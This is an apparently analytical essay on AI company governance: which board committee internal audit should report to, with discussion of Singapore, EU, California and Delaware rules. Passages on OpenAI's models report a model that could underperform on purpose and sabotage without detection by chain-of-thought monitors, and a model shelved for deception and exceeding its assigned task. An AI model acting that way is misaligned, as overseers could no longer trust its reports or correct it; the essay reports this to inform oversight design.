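Singapore's Code of Corporate Governance goes further than the rules of either American exchange. It makes the audit committee internal audit's "primary reporting line" and has that committee decide on the appointment, removal and pay of the head of internal audit. In its guidance on the provision, the Singapore Institute of Directors says management should not make these decisions, even when the company hires an outside firm to do the work. Like Schuett's proposal, the guidance supports giving this authority to the audit committee rather than to executives, but it does not compare the audit committee with another committee of independent directors.

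Companies listed in Singapore must follow the code's broad principles, but they may depart from a detailed provision like this one if they disclose the departure and explain how their practice serves the same principle. An AI company there could argue that an independent safety committee with the power to hire and dismiss auditors protects them from management equally well. The company could also have internal audit report primarily to the audit committee and secondarily to the safety committee, which the word "primary" seems to permit. The UK's code also works by "comply or explain" and has the audit committee monitor and review how effective internal audit is.

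### The European code of practice

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. Its safety chapter covers systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Commitment 8 requires signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the organisation.

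The code divides this responsibility into four roles: overseeing the company's management of systemic risk, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the risk's owner, and providing assurance that the whole process is adequate. These roles closely resemble the three lines model with a board above it. A company that fills them as the code describes can count on having met this part of the commitment.

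For oversight, the code suggests a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body, such as a council. Its examples for assurance are a chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a relevant sub-committee, supported by an internal audit function or an equivalent. The risk owner could be a head of research, but the person who monitors the owner must not also run research or product development.

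So the drafters treated an audit committee and a risk committee as equally suitable overseers, and a safety committee that oversees models is similar enough to a risk committee to qualify. The code requires that assurance be given to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body, but it doesn't specify who can approve the audit plan or dismiss the chief audit executive. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, likewise read it as letting the company decide who provides assurance and how it is structured. They found little evidence that assurance at AI companies yet covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

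The code expects internal audit or an equivalent to support a sub-committee that provides assurance. Without that support, the sub-committee would have the same weakness as Anthropic's board acting as the third line.

At OpenAI, the results of a safety audit would have to go to the Irish subsidiary's board or another suitable independent body. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could perhaps serve as such a body. It is less clear that reporting only to the commercial company's audit committee would be enough.

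### California's law on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its main governance duties on companies that develop the most capable models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Part of the framework must describe how the company uses internal governance to ensure that people carry out its processes. The Act does not require a board committee or internal audit for this purpose, though it separately requires an internal channel for whistleblowers.

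The Act lets a company choose which committee receives its safety audits. The duty to follow its published framework affects reporting lines more than the duty to describe its governance. If the framework promises that the safety committee will receive every safety audit, and the company stops sending them, it may be breaking the law as well as its own policy. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The company can change its arrangements, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

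The same duty means that some safety findings are also legal ones. In California, the late biological tests in the hypothetical case could violate the Act. Under NYSE rules, only the audit committee may help the board oversee legal compliance, so an NYSE company could not reasonably leave the late tests to its safety committee alone, whichever committee its internal auditors report to.

### Delaware law and the duty of oversight

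Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations. Delaware law lets a board delegate work to committees and doesn't require an audit committee, so a private company's board could give internal audit to any committee of its own directors. OpenAI's commercial board could not use this power to give internal audit to the Foundation's safety committee, which is a committee of a different board. That would need another legal route, such as a provision in the company's certificate of incorporation or an agreement between the two entities.

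Delaware directors also have a duty to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's central risks. The leading modern case is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2019. A shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a privately held ice cream maker, for failing to oversee food safety. The company's products had caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people, and it had recalled everything it sold.

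Blue Bell's managers had received a series of reports about contamination, but the board's minutes showed no sign that the directors had discussed them. The board had no food safety committee, no process that required managers to report on food safety, and no regular time for discussing it. The directors replied that the company had to meet government food safety rules, gave its employees safety manuals and commissioned audits from time to time. The court allowed the suit to proceed because none of this amounted to a system for informing the board about a risk that was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

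Shareholders seldom win such cases because they have to show that directors acted in bad faith, for instance by making no real attempt to set up a monitoring system or by knowingly ignoring warnings. A board that tried but did the job badly will usually escape liability. The *Marchand* court also ruled at an early stage, when it had to assume that the shareholder's factual claims were true. Still, a Delaware judge later allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over aircraft safety, so the principle extends beyond food.

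At a company whose main product is an AI model, severe model risk would probably count as a central risk. *Marchand* therefore gives the directors a good reason to have safety findings reported regularly to a committee and to keep minutes of the discussion. Either committee could receive the findings, but the directors would have little protection if the audit committee spent every meeting on the accounts, or if the safety committee discussed new models but never heard whether staff had followed the framework. Blue Bell's occasional audits did not help its directors because the board had no regular way of learning the results.

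### Who must hold each power

The table applies these rules to the powers in the functional reporting line. "Open" means that neither American securities law nor the exchange assigns the power to a particular committee. Companies that have signed the EU code must also ensure that assurance about systemic risk reaches the board or another suitable independent body, wherever their shares trade.

| Power | Private company | Nasdaq company | NYSE company |
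|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Open | Open | Open, but the audit committee helps oversee the design of a new function |
| Plan | Open | Open | Open, within the audit committee's oversight of performance |
| Budget | Open | Open | Approval open; the audit committee should discuss budget and staffing with the outside auditor |
| Appointment and removal | Open | Open | Open on paper, though sole control by another committee would be hard to defend |
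| Pay and appraisal | Open | Open | Pay open; the audit committee helps the board oversee the function's performance |
| Results | Open | Significant weaknesses in financial controls must reach the audit committee; otherwise open | The audit committee must receive assessments and meet the auditors separately; other committees may also receive results |
| Unresolved risk | Open | Open | Open, but the audit committee must discuss risk management policies and help oversee legal compliance |
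| Quality | Open | Open | The audit committee helps the board oversee performance and may not hand this to another committee |

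## The case for reporting to the audit committee

Private AI companies and those listed on Nasdaq can mostly choose which committee directs internal audit, so supporters of the audit committee need an argument that does not depend on listing rules. Professional bodies of internal auditors, authors of governance codes and directors who chair audit committees have supplied most of one. They wanted to protect auditors from executives, and they were not comparing the audit committee with a safety committee. Applied to an AI company, their case has five premises:

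1. One committee should hire, protect and remove the chief audit executive.
2. Audit committees already have working habits that make audits effective.
3. Much of a safety audit tests ordinary controls, which these committees know how to judge.
4. Safety failures have legal and financial consequences that the audit committee already oversees.
5. A committee that takes no part in release decisions can judge them more freely.

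### One committee to hire and dismiss the auditor

The Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary benchmark for organisations in the UK and Ireland, concentrates power over internal audit in the chair of the audit committee. The chair appoints the chief audit executive, decides when they should leave, sets their objectives, appraises them at least once a year and recommends their pay. The appraisal takes the chief executive's views into account, but the chair is accountable for it. The committee as a whole approves the internal audit plan and budget. Once a chief audit executive has served seven years, the committee must discuss every year whether they are still independent.

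Audit committee chairs helped write this code, so it is unsurprising that it gives them so much authority. But the code also addressed a real problem. A contributor to NEDonBoard's *Audit, risk and internal control*, who has worked on the code since 2013, recalls that it began with regulators' concerns about the financial sector's failure to prevent the 2008 crisis. At the time, companies often overlooked internal audit, even when its teams did exceptional work. The code made internal audit's primary reporting line the one to the audit committee chair and its secondary line the one to the chief executive.

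The Chartered IIA's *The case for an independent reporting line* describes how executives interfere with auditors who lack such a line. They soften reports before directors see them, withhold information, push for a harmless audit plan and ask the chief audit executive to stay away from important meetings. They also give auditors operational jobs, such as running the whistleblowing channel, which the auditors then cannot check objectively. The guidance also warns that people easily overstep the boundaries of a dual reporting line, which can leave auditors independent only on paper. That warning concerns a dual line to a director and an executive, so applying it to two board committees is an extrapolation.

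The concern about splitting oversight of internal audit between two committees seems fair. Suppose an AI company's auditors want money for a specialist who can check its biological tests. The finance chief tells the audit committee that this is a technical matter for the safety committee. The head of research tells the safety committee that audit budgets are the audit committee's business. Neither executive has lied, but the auditors don't get their specialist. If one committee chair controlled the budget, the auditors would know whom to ask for the money.

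A single chair can also act faster. Gomez and colleagues describe unscheduled reviews, used after a safety incident or sudden change, that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. They also report that major model releases came roughly every 110 days. If two committees have to agree to a change in the audit plan, and one of them doesn't meet for another month, the review may finish after the next model is out.

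These arguments support putting one committee in charge, but that could be the safety committee. Defenders of the audit committee can reply that a company needs financial audits whatever it does about safety, and that the directors responsible for the accounts need auditors they can direct. If one committee must supervise the whole function, that makes the audit committee the natural choice. A company could instead set up a separate safety audit team, but with the three to five auditors Schuett proposes in total, it would be dividing a very small group.

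Reporting to only one committee also creates a single point of failure. A committee chair who is close to the chief executive could cut the auditors' budget or replace them, and other directors would have no authority to object except by taking the matter to the full board. Under the code, auditors should also attend and report to other board committees where appropriate, and at least once a year give them an overall opinion on whether the company is staying within the risks its board has accepted. This partly addresses the problem, since a safety committee included in this way could question the auditors in person. But it still could not order an audit, and it might not learn of the chief audit executive's dismissal until afterwards.

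### Habits that make audits effective

Rittenberg's *Interacting with Audit Committees* lists the finance chief, the chief lawyer, the outside auditor and tax managers among the usual attendees at audit committee meetings, and the chief executive sometimes attends too. Auditors may hold back criticism of an executive who is in the room, so most audit committees also hold private sessions in which the chief audit executive talks to the directors alone. Rittenberg advises putting these on the regular schedule. Otherwise the auditor has to request one, which alerts everyone that something is wrong.

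Tapestry Networks' *The evolving role of internal audit* (2026), an account of four meetings of American audit committee chairs in late 2025, shows how active some of them are. One chair works with the committee to write the head of internal audit's annual appraisal and helps design that person's development plan. Others stressed they want to hear about problems early. Susan Coleman, who runs internal audit at the camera maker GoPro, said once auditors trust the chair, they will mention things that aren't in the slides.

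Audit committees also follow up. Under the Chartered IIA's code, auditors give the committee their own view of management's plans for fixing weaknesses and point out significant delays. The plans can include restricting further business until the fix is in place, which at an AI company could mean holding the next release. If the research staff promised in March to schedule biological tests automatically and had not done so by September, auditors would keep reporting the task to the committee as overdue. North American audit committees met about six times a year in the 2015 survey that Rittenberg analyses. At that rate, with a model release every 110 days, directors could usually ask about the fix at least once before the next one.

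Having an audit committee doesn't guarantee these habits. In the same survey, a quarter of chief audit executives with an audit committee didn't meet privately with it even once a year. In North America the figure was 16%. Jean-Pierre Garitte, a former chair of the IIA whom Rittenberg interviewed, explained that many European committees would think it inappropriate to ask top executives to leave the room. The survey is more than ten years old, and practice may have improved since.

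These habits don't require knowledge of accounting either. A safety committee could schedule private sessions and ask for a list of overdue remedies at its next meeting. But the audit committee needs these routines for the accounts anyway, and its members have probably used them on other boards, which seems to give it a head start of a year or two. The head start may be smaller at Anthropic, where Chris Liddell, who has worked as a finance chief, sits on the safety and risk committee.

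Some of the attitudes that come with these habits suit safety less well. Conan Wiersema, chief accounting officer of the investment research firm Morningstar, told the chairs that "internal audit cannot hinder progress" when companies adopt new technology. One chair did not want risk tolerance so low that it ruled out opportunities before anyone had explored them. Both were discussing companies that use AI tools, where too much caution mostly reduces efficiency. A safety auditor at an AI company may have to hinder progress for three weeks while somebody runs a test. Staff tell more to auditors who have a reputation for being cooperative. But a board that wants that benefit without auditors becoming reluctant to delay releases would have to make the framework's limits firm enough that auditors don't bargain over them.

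### Ordinary controls

Suppose internal auditors at a bank find that 40 people kept access to the payments system after moving to other jobs. An experienced audit committee knows to ask who was supposed to remove the access, whether anyone used it, why the monthly review missed it, and whether other systems are affected. The same questions apply if auditors at an AI company find that 40 people kept access to the weights of an unreleased model. Most of them also apply to missing logs, skipped approvals and an incident report that never reached the right executive.

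Auditing these controls is also less disruptive. Gomez and colleagues find that audits of the systems around a model usually don't hold up a release directly, whereas audits of the model itself can. Outside evaluators already test models for dangerous capabilities, but those tests largely miss weak access controls and flawed safety processes. An audit committee that sent its auditors to check access and approvals would therefore cover areas that few others check.

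Audit committees have also been taking on work beyond financial reporting for years. Rittenberg described agendas that had expanded to include cybersecurity, compliance and risk management. The Chartered IIA's code puts AI within internal audit's scope and warns against deciding which controls matter by financial importance alone. One chair at the Tapestry Networks meetings described internal audit as "making sure that we're following the rules we set up," which covers cases like the late biological tests.

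Under the profession's own code, however, auditors should do more than check whether rules were followed. Where relevant, they should assess the quality of the first and second lines' work as well as the process, and they should always consider actual outcomes. For a biological weapons test, that means asking whether the test would catch a dangerous model. Gomez and colleagues make the related point that audits of the systems around a model cannot establish whether a decision to deploy was right given what the model can do. An audit committee that considers only the controls it understands will therefore get competent answers about only part of what auditors should assess.

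The usual reply is that outside specialists can supply the missing knowledge. Under the code, the chief audit executive regularly tells the audit committee what skills the work needs and whether the budget covers them. Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, in which the company's own auditors run the audit and outside specialists do the technical parts. Co-sourcing would let an audit committee commission a good audit of a biological test, but it would not equip the committee to settle a dispute over the results.

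### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands to each company ran to 50 pages. They covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On October 26, the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, the agency also demanded that Anthropic executives testify.

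*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. An audit committee would expect to hear about these consequences, even though an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

The FTC can act against AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, including misleading users. An investigator who has both the marketing materials and the safeguard records can compare what a company promised with what it did. Internal auditors could make the same comparison earlier. Suppose they found that a safeguard was switched off in one product, although the company's website said it covered all of them. A safety committee would probably have the safeguard switched on. An audit committee would be more likely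 to ask what the company had told customers in the meantime, whether its lawyers knew, and whether it needed to mention the lapse in its next filing to investors.

However, an audit committee could learn all this from a copy of the report, without directing the auditors. The FTC example is good evidence that some safety findings must reach the audit committee quickly, but weaker evidence that the committee should decide which safety audits to do.

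Treating safety as a source of legal and financial trouble is also dangerous, because the risk to shareholders can be much smaller than the risk to everyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus has little about the latter. If a company is worth $500 billion, and a lapse adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million. But shareholders can lose at most the value of the company, so their expected loss is no more than $5 million. A committee that ranked audits by shareholders' exposure would put this lapse below a fairly ordinary billing problem.

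Audit committees don't have to rank risks that way. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are public benefit corporations, so they must also consider the interests of people materially affected by their conduct. A board could write that duty into the audit committee's charter and tell the chief audit executive to rank safety risks by the harm to outsiders. It is harder to know whether directors chosen for their financial experience would follow that ranking when it conflicted with the other one.

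### Distance from release decisions

Under the Chartered IIA's code, internal auditors can examine the information that the board and its committees received, but they don't second-guess the decisions. For major events such as a new product, they should also consider whether that information was fair and balanced and whether people followed the procedures. At an AI company, auditors could compare the briefing that directors saw before a release with the underlying test results.

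Suppose the briefing said that all biological tests were complete when two were not, and the safety committee relied on it and let the release go ahead. If internal audit then reported the error to that committee, its members would be judging their own work. They might react well, but an audit committee that had no part in the release would have less reason to play the error down. This conclusion about committees isn't in the code, but it follows naturally from the rule that auditors should not check their own work.

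This concern matters more when the safety committee is more involved. OpenAI's can halt a release, so letting one proceed is a decision its members may later want to defend. Anthropic's has a lighter role and less to defend. In the exceptional cases where Anthropic's whole board must approve a risk report, the audit committee's members also take part in the decision. Because the board is small, the two committees may also share a member, who would bring the safety committee's commitments to the audit committee.

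Audit committee members also have an interest in releases, because they oversee accounts that depend on the revenue. If a model is delayed, the company may miss its forecasts and have to explain this to investors. Any director of the same company shares this interest to some degree, so at Anthropic it doesn't favour either committee much. At OpenAI it favours the safety committee, which belongs to the Foundation. An audit committee of commercial directors would be less involved in release decisions but would have a stronger financial interest in them. The argument for the audit committee is therefore strongest where the safety committee helps decide on releases and both committees have similar financial interests.

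### Adding a safety expert or outside advisers

The obvious way to fix the audit committee's lack of technical knowledge is to add a member who has some. The chief audit executive would still report to one committee, and the private sessions and the list of overdue remedies would continue. If the head of research defended the late biological tests by pointing out that earlier versions of the model had passed, a director who knew the field could ask how much more training the new versions had received and how close the earlier ones had come to failing. The director could also notice from the audit plan that nobody had ever checked whether the biological test works. Noticing that gap may be the more valuable contribution, because the other members can tell when a dispute is technical but are unlikely to notice a missing audit.

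Many audit committees already rely on one financial expert, but accounting has detailed standards, and an outside auditor checks the result. In AI safety, two capable researchers could disagree about whether three weeks of untested internal use was dangerous. The other members couldn't tell which was right, so the committee's judgement on technical questions would in practice be the opinion of its one safety expert. Adding that expert also wouldn't give the committee more time for safety or change what the other members worry about.

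Finding the right person would also be difficult. Many people who know frontier models well have worked for the companies that build them, own their shares or advise them for a fee, and a listed company can't put someone it pays for advice on its audit committee. The easiest recruit would be a member of the safety committee, but that person may have helped decide on the release under audit. The audit committee would then lose some of the distance from those decisions that made it attractive. A company that wants this expertise on its audit committee should look for a new director, and probably two, so that they can disagree with each other.

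Outside advisers are quicker to arrange. The committee can choose a different one for each dispute, and an adviser hired by the directors is less dependent on the head of research than one hired by management. But advisers answer the questions they are given, so they are less likely to notice that a needed audit was never planned. Chairs at the Tapestry Networks meetings also worried that outside teams miss things that people in the company would catch. This problem is worse at an AI company, which may not let outsiders see its most sensitive records for security reasons. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. An adviser working for the audit committee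 on the same terms could judge whether the head of research's argument made sense, but would need the internal auditors to check that the records behind it were accurate.

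## The case for reporting to the safety committee

An obvious reason to have internal auditors report on safety to a committee whose members understand AI safety is that it could settle some technical disputes without an adviser. Yet nobody seems to have published an argument for this arrangement at an AI company. Schuett comes closest, suggesting that the board might want summary reports before its risk committee meets, but still prefers the audit committee. A case for the safety committee therefore has to start from premises about what directors know, how much time they have, how auditors respond to the people who appraise them, and who can stop a release or open restricted files.

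### Understanding a finding

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour (acting against its developers' intentions) as the previous model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

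Someone who knows the field would connect these two results and ask whether the flags fell partly because the monitors now catch less. OpenAI has a partial answer, which is that the evasion appeared mostly in tests where the model was told to evade, and that Astra also did better on its alignment tests overall. An auditor could also check how many of the flags depended on reading the chain of thought. But a director who missed the connection would have no reason to ask for that check, and would probably find the lower number of flags reassuring.

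Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, gives four reasons why a company's evaluations may mislead it. Nobody may have tested for a particular capability. Results from the lab may not carry over to real use. The people who evaluate a model during its development often also build it, so they have a reason to play down bad results. And a test that looks only at behaviour can fail if the model learns to behave deceptively. Schuett suggests that auditors try to predict later evaluation results from earlier ones, to check how well the results generalise. An audit committee can see that a test was three weeks late, but if the auditors' predictions were badly wrong for one model out of three, it would struggle to decide whether that was more worrying than the delay.

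The argument for reporting to the safety committee depends on who sits on that committee. The argument is strong at OpenAI, where the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The OpenAI Foundation also announced that Paul Christiano was joining both the committee and the Foundation's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government. The argument is much weaker at Anthropic, whose committee members come from the drug industry and corporate finance.

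### Time on the agenda

Audit committees reported growing workloads long before anyone asked them to oversee AI. KPMG (2014) surveyed 1,500 audit committee members, and 75% said their duties took more time than two years earlier, including 24% who said significantly more. About 40% found it increasingly difficult to oversee all the major risks on their agenda with the time and expertise they had. Thirty-five percent said their board had recently moved some risk oversight between committees to balance the workload.

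Since then, many audit committees have also taken on cybersecurity. In Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report 2025* (2025), 62% of audit committees had primary oversight of cybersecurity risk, while 23% of respondents said the full board had it. Outside financial reporting and internal controls, half ranked it as their top priority for the next 12 months. Most large companies have no other obvious committee for such work. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Oversight in the AI Era* (2025), only 12% of companies in the S&P 500 have a board risk committee, and most of those are in financial services.

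These figures show that agendas are crowded, but they don't show that audit committees oversee the added subjects badly. KPMG's survey is also more than ten years old, and its respondents were describing their own workload. Still, a rough calculation suggests that lack of time would be a serious problem at an AI company. If the audit committee holds six three-hour meetings a year and spends two and a half hours of each on the accounts, the outside auditor and cybersecurity, it has three hours a year left for safety. With a major release every 110 days, that is less than an hour per model.

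A safety committee also has a full agenda, but that work would prepare its members for audit findings. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, receives briefings on evaluations before major releases and reports on models already in use. Its members would already know the model and the test behind a finding, whereas an audit committee might spend half of its hour on background. This advantage shrinks if the same few directors sit on both committees, as they may have to at Anthropic, because the second committee then adds meetings but no new directors.

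### How the supervisor shapes the audit

Auditors tend to examine what their supervisors care about. In *Serving two masters*, Abbott, Parker and Peters (2010) surveyed heads of internal audit at Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. They measured how much more control the audit committee had over internal audit than management did, based on who received the auditors' reports, who could dismiss the head of internal audit and who controlled its budget. Where the audit committee had more control, the auditors spent a larger share of their hours on internal controls.

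The two masters in the title are the audit committee and management, so the study does not compare two board committees. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a company that had just discovered weak controls might both strengthen its audit committee and order more testing. But the result is what one would expect if auditors focus on what their supervisor cares about, because audit committees had strong reasons to care about internal controls in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

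The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom offered a general explanation in 1991. In their multitask model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer bases part of the employee's pay on measured results. If two tasks compete for the same hours, raising the reward for one discourages work on the other, because each hour spent on the other now means giving up a larger reward. When one task is hard to measure, a strong reward for the other can draw nearly all the effort away from it. The employer may then do better to pay a flat salary.

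A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the committee's appraisal of the chief audit executive could affect an audit plan. Four auditors have 6,000 hours a year to divide between financial controls (F hours) and safety (S hours). Auditors usually find more in their first hours on a subject than in later ones, so in this example the value of the work rises with the square root of the hours. The committee rates the chief audit executive at a√F + b√S, where a and b measure how well it recognises good financial work and good safety work. The chief audit executive gets the best appraisal by dividing the hours so that F/S = (a/b)².

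| Committee that appraises the chief audit executive | a : b | Financial hours | Safety hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises both kinds of work equally well | 1 : 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Audit committee | 3 : 1 | 5,400 | 600 |
| Safety committee | 1 : 3 | 600 | 5,400 |
| Safety committee, if financial controls need at least 4,000 hours | 1 : 3 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Audit committee, if the plan reserves 2,000 hours for safety | 3 : 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

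The directors on the audit committee in this example may care about safety as much as about the accounts, but they are worse at recognising good safety work, and this is enough to reduce safety work to a tenth of the audit plan. A safety committee would distort the plan in the opposite direction. But at a listed company, the legal duty to assess financial controls limits how far financial work can shrink. Safety work usually has no such minimum, so it can shrink much further.

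Testing financial controls can easily take up all of a small audit team's time. Sergio Rodriguez, head of internal audit at Watsco, budgets about 5,000 hours a year for an outside firm to do it, according to Tapestry Networks. At 1,500 hours per person, that is the work of more than three full-time auditors, or most of the team Schuett proposes. OpenAI may soon need this testing too, since it was preparing for an expected share sale in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Like Watsco, it could hire an outside firm, which would leave its own auditors more time for other subjects.

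OpenAI's job advertisements give a hint of the new team's priorities. The one for a finance and operations audit leader lists technology, cybersecurity, finance, compliance, operations and data as areas where the team will look for major risks. It doesn't list model safety, though the advertisement for a technology audit leader mentions model governance.

The last row of the table shows that an audit committee could get the same hours for safety by reserving them in the plan. The model also leaves out professional duty, and most auditors don't work only for a good appraisal. But reserving hours doesn't determine how auditors use them. An auditor who wants the committee to notice the work would still rather compare test dates with deadlines than find out whether a biological test detects anything. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can do better by giving the easily measured tasks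 to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. This supports having a separate safety audit team report to the safety committee, if the company can afford enough auditors for two teams.

The committees may also weigh the same risk differently. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring require the company to consider only its mission when making safety and security decisions, which the safety committee oversees. That committee would therefore have less reason than an audit committee to rank audits by their importance to shareholders.

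### Acting before the next release

OpenAI made several large safety decisions within two months in 2026. On August 7 it said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18 it announced a pause in some of its model work. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and had also launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna by the end of the month.

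On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Jain was explaining the company's decision, so the episode is not evidence that the Safety and Security Committee made it.

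Speed matters for both committees. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra 52 days after first warning about it and 25 days after releasing it. A committee that met every two months could have missed the whole sequence. Even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, so one ordered when Astra came out would have ended too late to inform the decision to shelve it.

To be useful at this pace, auditors have to check controls before a dispute arises. OpenAI says it now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Auditors could test whether staff can get around the block, then monitor it automatically. Gomez and colleagues call this continuous auditing and think it suits controls around the model best. It requires engineering skills that many audit teams lack, and somebody also has to check the monitoring tools. In the hypothetical case of the late biological tests, a program that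 compared the test date with the first day of internal use could have raised an alert that day.

OpenAI's safety committee can act on the alert by holding a release until the company fixes the problem, whereas an audit committee would normally have to persuade managers or the full board to do so. The safety committee could use this power even if it only received a copy of the audit report. But if it also directs internal audit, it can say before the vote that it won't let the release proceed until the auditors confirm that the missing tests took place. Otherwise, it would first have to ask another committee to change the audit plan.

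Tying audits to releases in this way puts pressure on the auditors, because managers waiting to launch a model will press for a quick, favourable answer. A chief audit executive who gives one has taken part in the release and can't later audit it freely. The auditors should therefore confirm facts, such as whether a test ran and what it measured, and leave the release decision to others. The case for reporting to the safety committee because of its authority is also weaker at Anthropic, where the safety and risk committee only helps oversee model safety.

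### Access to sensitive evidence

Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors need into four types. Structural information includes organisation charts and board minutes. Procedural information covers how controls should work. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows how people use them in practice. Technical information includes evaluation results, system logs and model weights. Operational and technical information are generally the most sensitive, but without them auditors can confirm only that a control is well designed. If auditors can't get enough evidence, they should offer only limited assurance and explain what was missing.

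Suppose the head of research refuses to show auditors the raw results of a biological test because a leak could help terrorists. The reason may be genuine, or it may be an excuse to hide a poor test. Schuett wants auditors to report such refusals to the board, which can take them up with management. A director who knows the field can suggest a solution. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, studied deceptive behaviour in two OpenAI models with time-limited and rate-limited access to their chains of thought. The director could cite this example and ask why the company's own auditors can't see the test results under similar restrictions.

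OpenAI's policy also lets its safety committee require reports and information from the company's leadership, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' published policies. A committee with this power can help an auditor whom managers have turned away, provided it hears about the refusal.

Secrecy is another reason to report to the safety committee, though it seems a weaker one. An audit report on a failed safeguard may have to explain how to get around it. The executives and outside auditors who attend audit committee meetings rarely need to know this. The safety committee already hears about evaluations, so sending the report there would spread the details less widely. But a chief audit executive could give the audit committee a version without the method, which would usually be enough for directors mainly concerned with whether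 the company fixed the safeguard.

### Auditing the committee's own work

The main objection to this arrangement is self-review, since auditors who report to the safety committee would sometimes have to judge the people who set their budget. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), its safety committee is responsible for approving the company's framework for model launches and reviews evaluations before major releases. Gomez and colleagues include board oversight, safety committees and release approvals among the subjects of governance-level audits. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *About the profession frequently asked questions* says auditors should have no "involvement with or allegiance to" the area they audit. A chief audit executive whose job depends on the safety committee would find it hard to meet that standard when auditing the committee's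 work.

How much this matters depends on the audit. In the invented case, the research staff ran two tests late and the committee had no part in it, so its members can judge the finding freely. If the auditors decide that the testing rule itself was too weak, they are criticising a document that the committee approved. A misleading briefing before a release is a mixed case, because the members may also have failed to ask an obvious question. If the auditors are checking whether the members read the briefing at all, the committee can't sensibly supervise that audit. Most audits in a safety plan would probably resemble the case of the late tests, because they would cover areas such as access rights, logs and incident response.

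Audit committees have the same problem with financial reporting. They review the accounts before publication, discuss difficult accounting judgements with managers and choose the outside auditor. If internal auditors later find that the company recorded revenue too early, they report it to the same directors who had reviewed those accounts. American lawmakers and stock exchanges gave audit committees these duties anyway, and few people think the conflict should disqualify them.

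However, outsiders limit the harm that an audit committee's self-review can do. Independent bodies write the accounting standards, an outside auditor gives an opinion on the accounts every year, and regulators can pursue a company whose accounts are wrong. A safety committee works largely from a framework that the company wrote, and usually no outsider gives a yearly opinion on whether staff followed it. Its members could explain away a finding with much less risk of being contradicted. This makes the conflict more dangerous in the safety committee, though it is similar in both.

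The simplest remedy is to have the audit committee or the full board commission any audit of the safety committee's own conduct. These audits need little safety expertise, because auditors mostly have to read minutes and compare documents to check whether the committee met, received complete papers and recorded its reasons. Directors with finance backgrounds can judge that work well. Audits of whether the framework is strong enough are harder to assign, since the safety committee approved it and the audit committee may not understand it. The board could hire an outside expert for those audits who reports to all the directors.

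Asking conflicted directors to step aside would help less on a smaller committee. On a committee of four, one member who had strongly backed a release could leave the room while the other three discussed a finding about it. With only two members, as Anthropic's committee appears to have, one person would be left, and probably nobody if both had supported the release.

Regular outside reviews of internal audit would also help. The 2024 Standards require one at least every five years, while Schuett suggests every two to three. The shorter interval looks better for auditors who report to a safety committee, because a company could make more than a dozen major releases in five years. The reviewer should also speak to directors who don't sit on the committee, because otherwise the committee would be the first to hear that its auditors had been too lenient with it.

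### New committees with little audit experience

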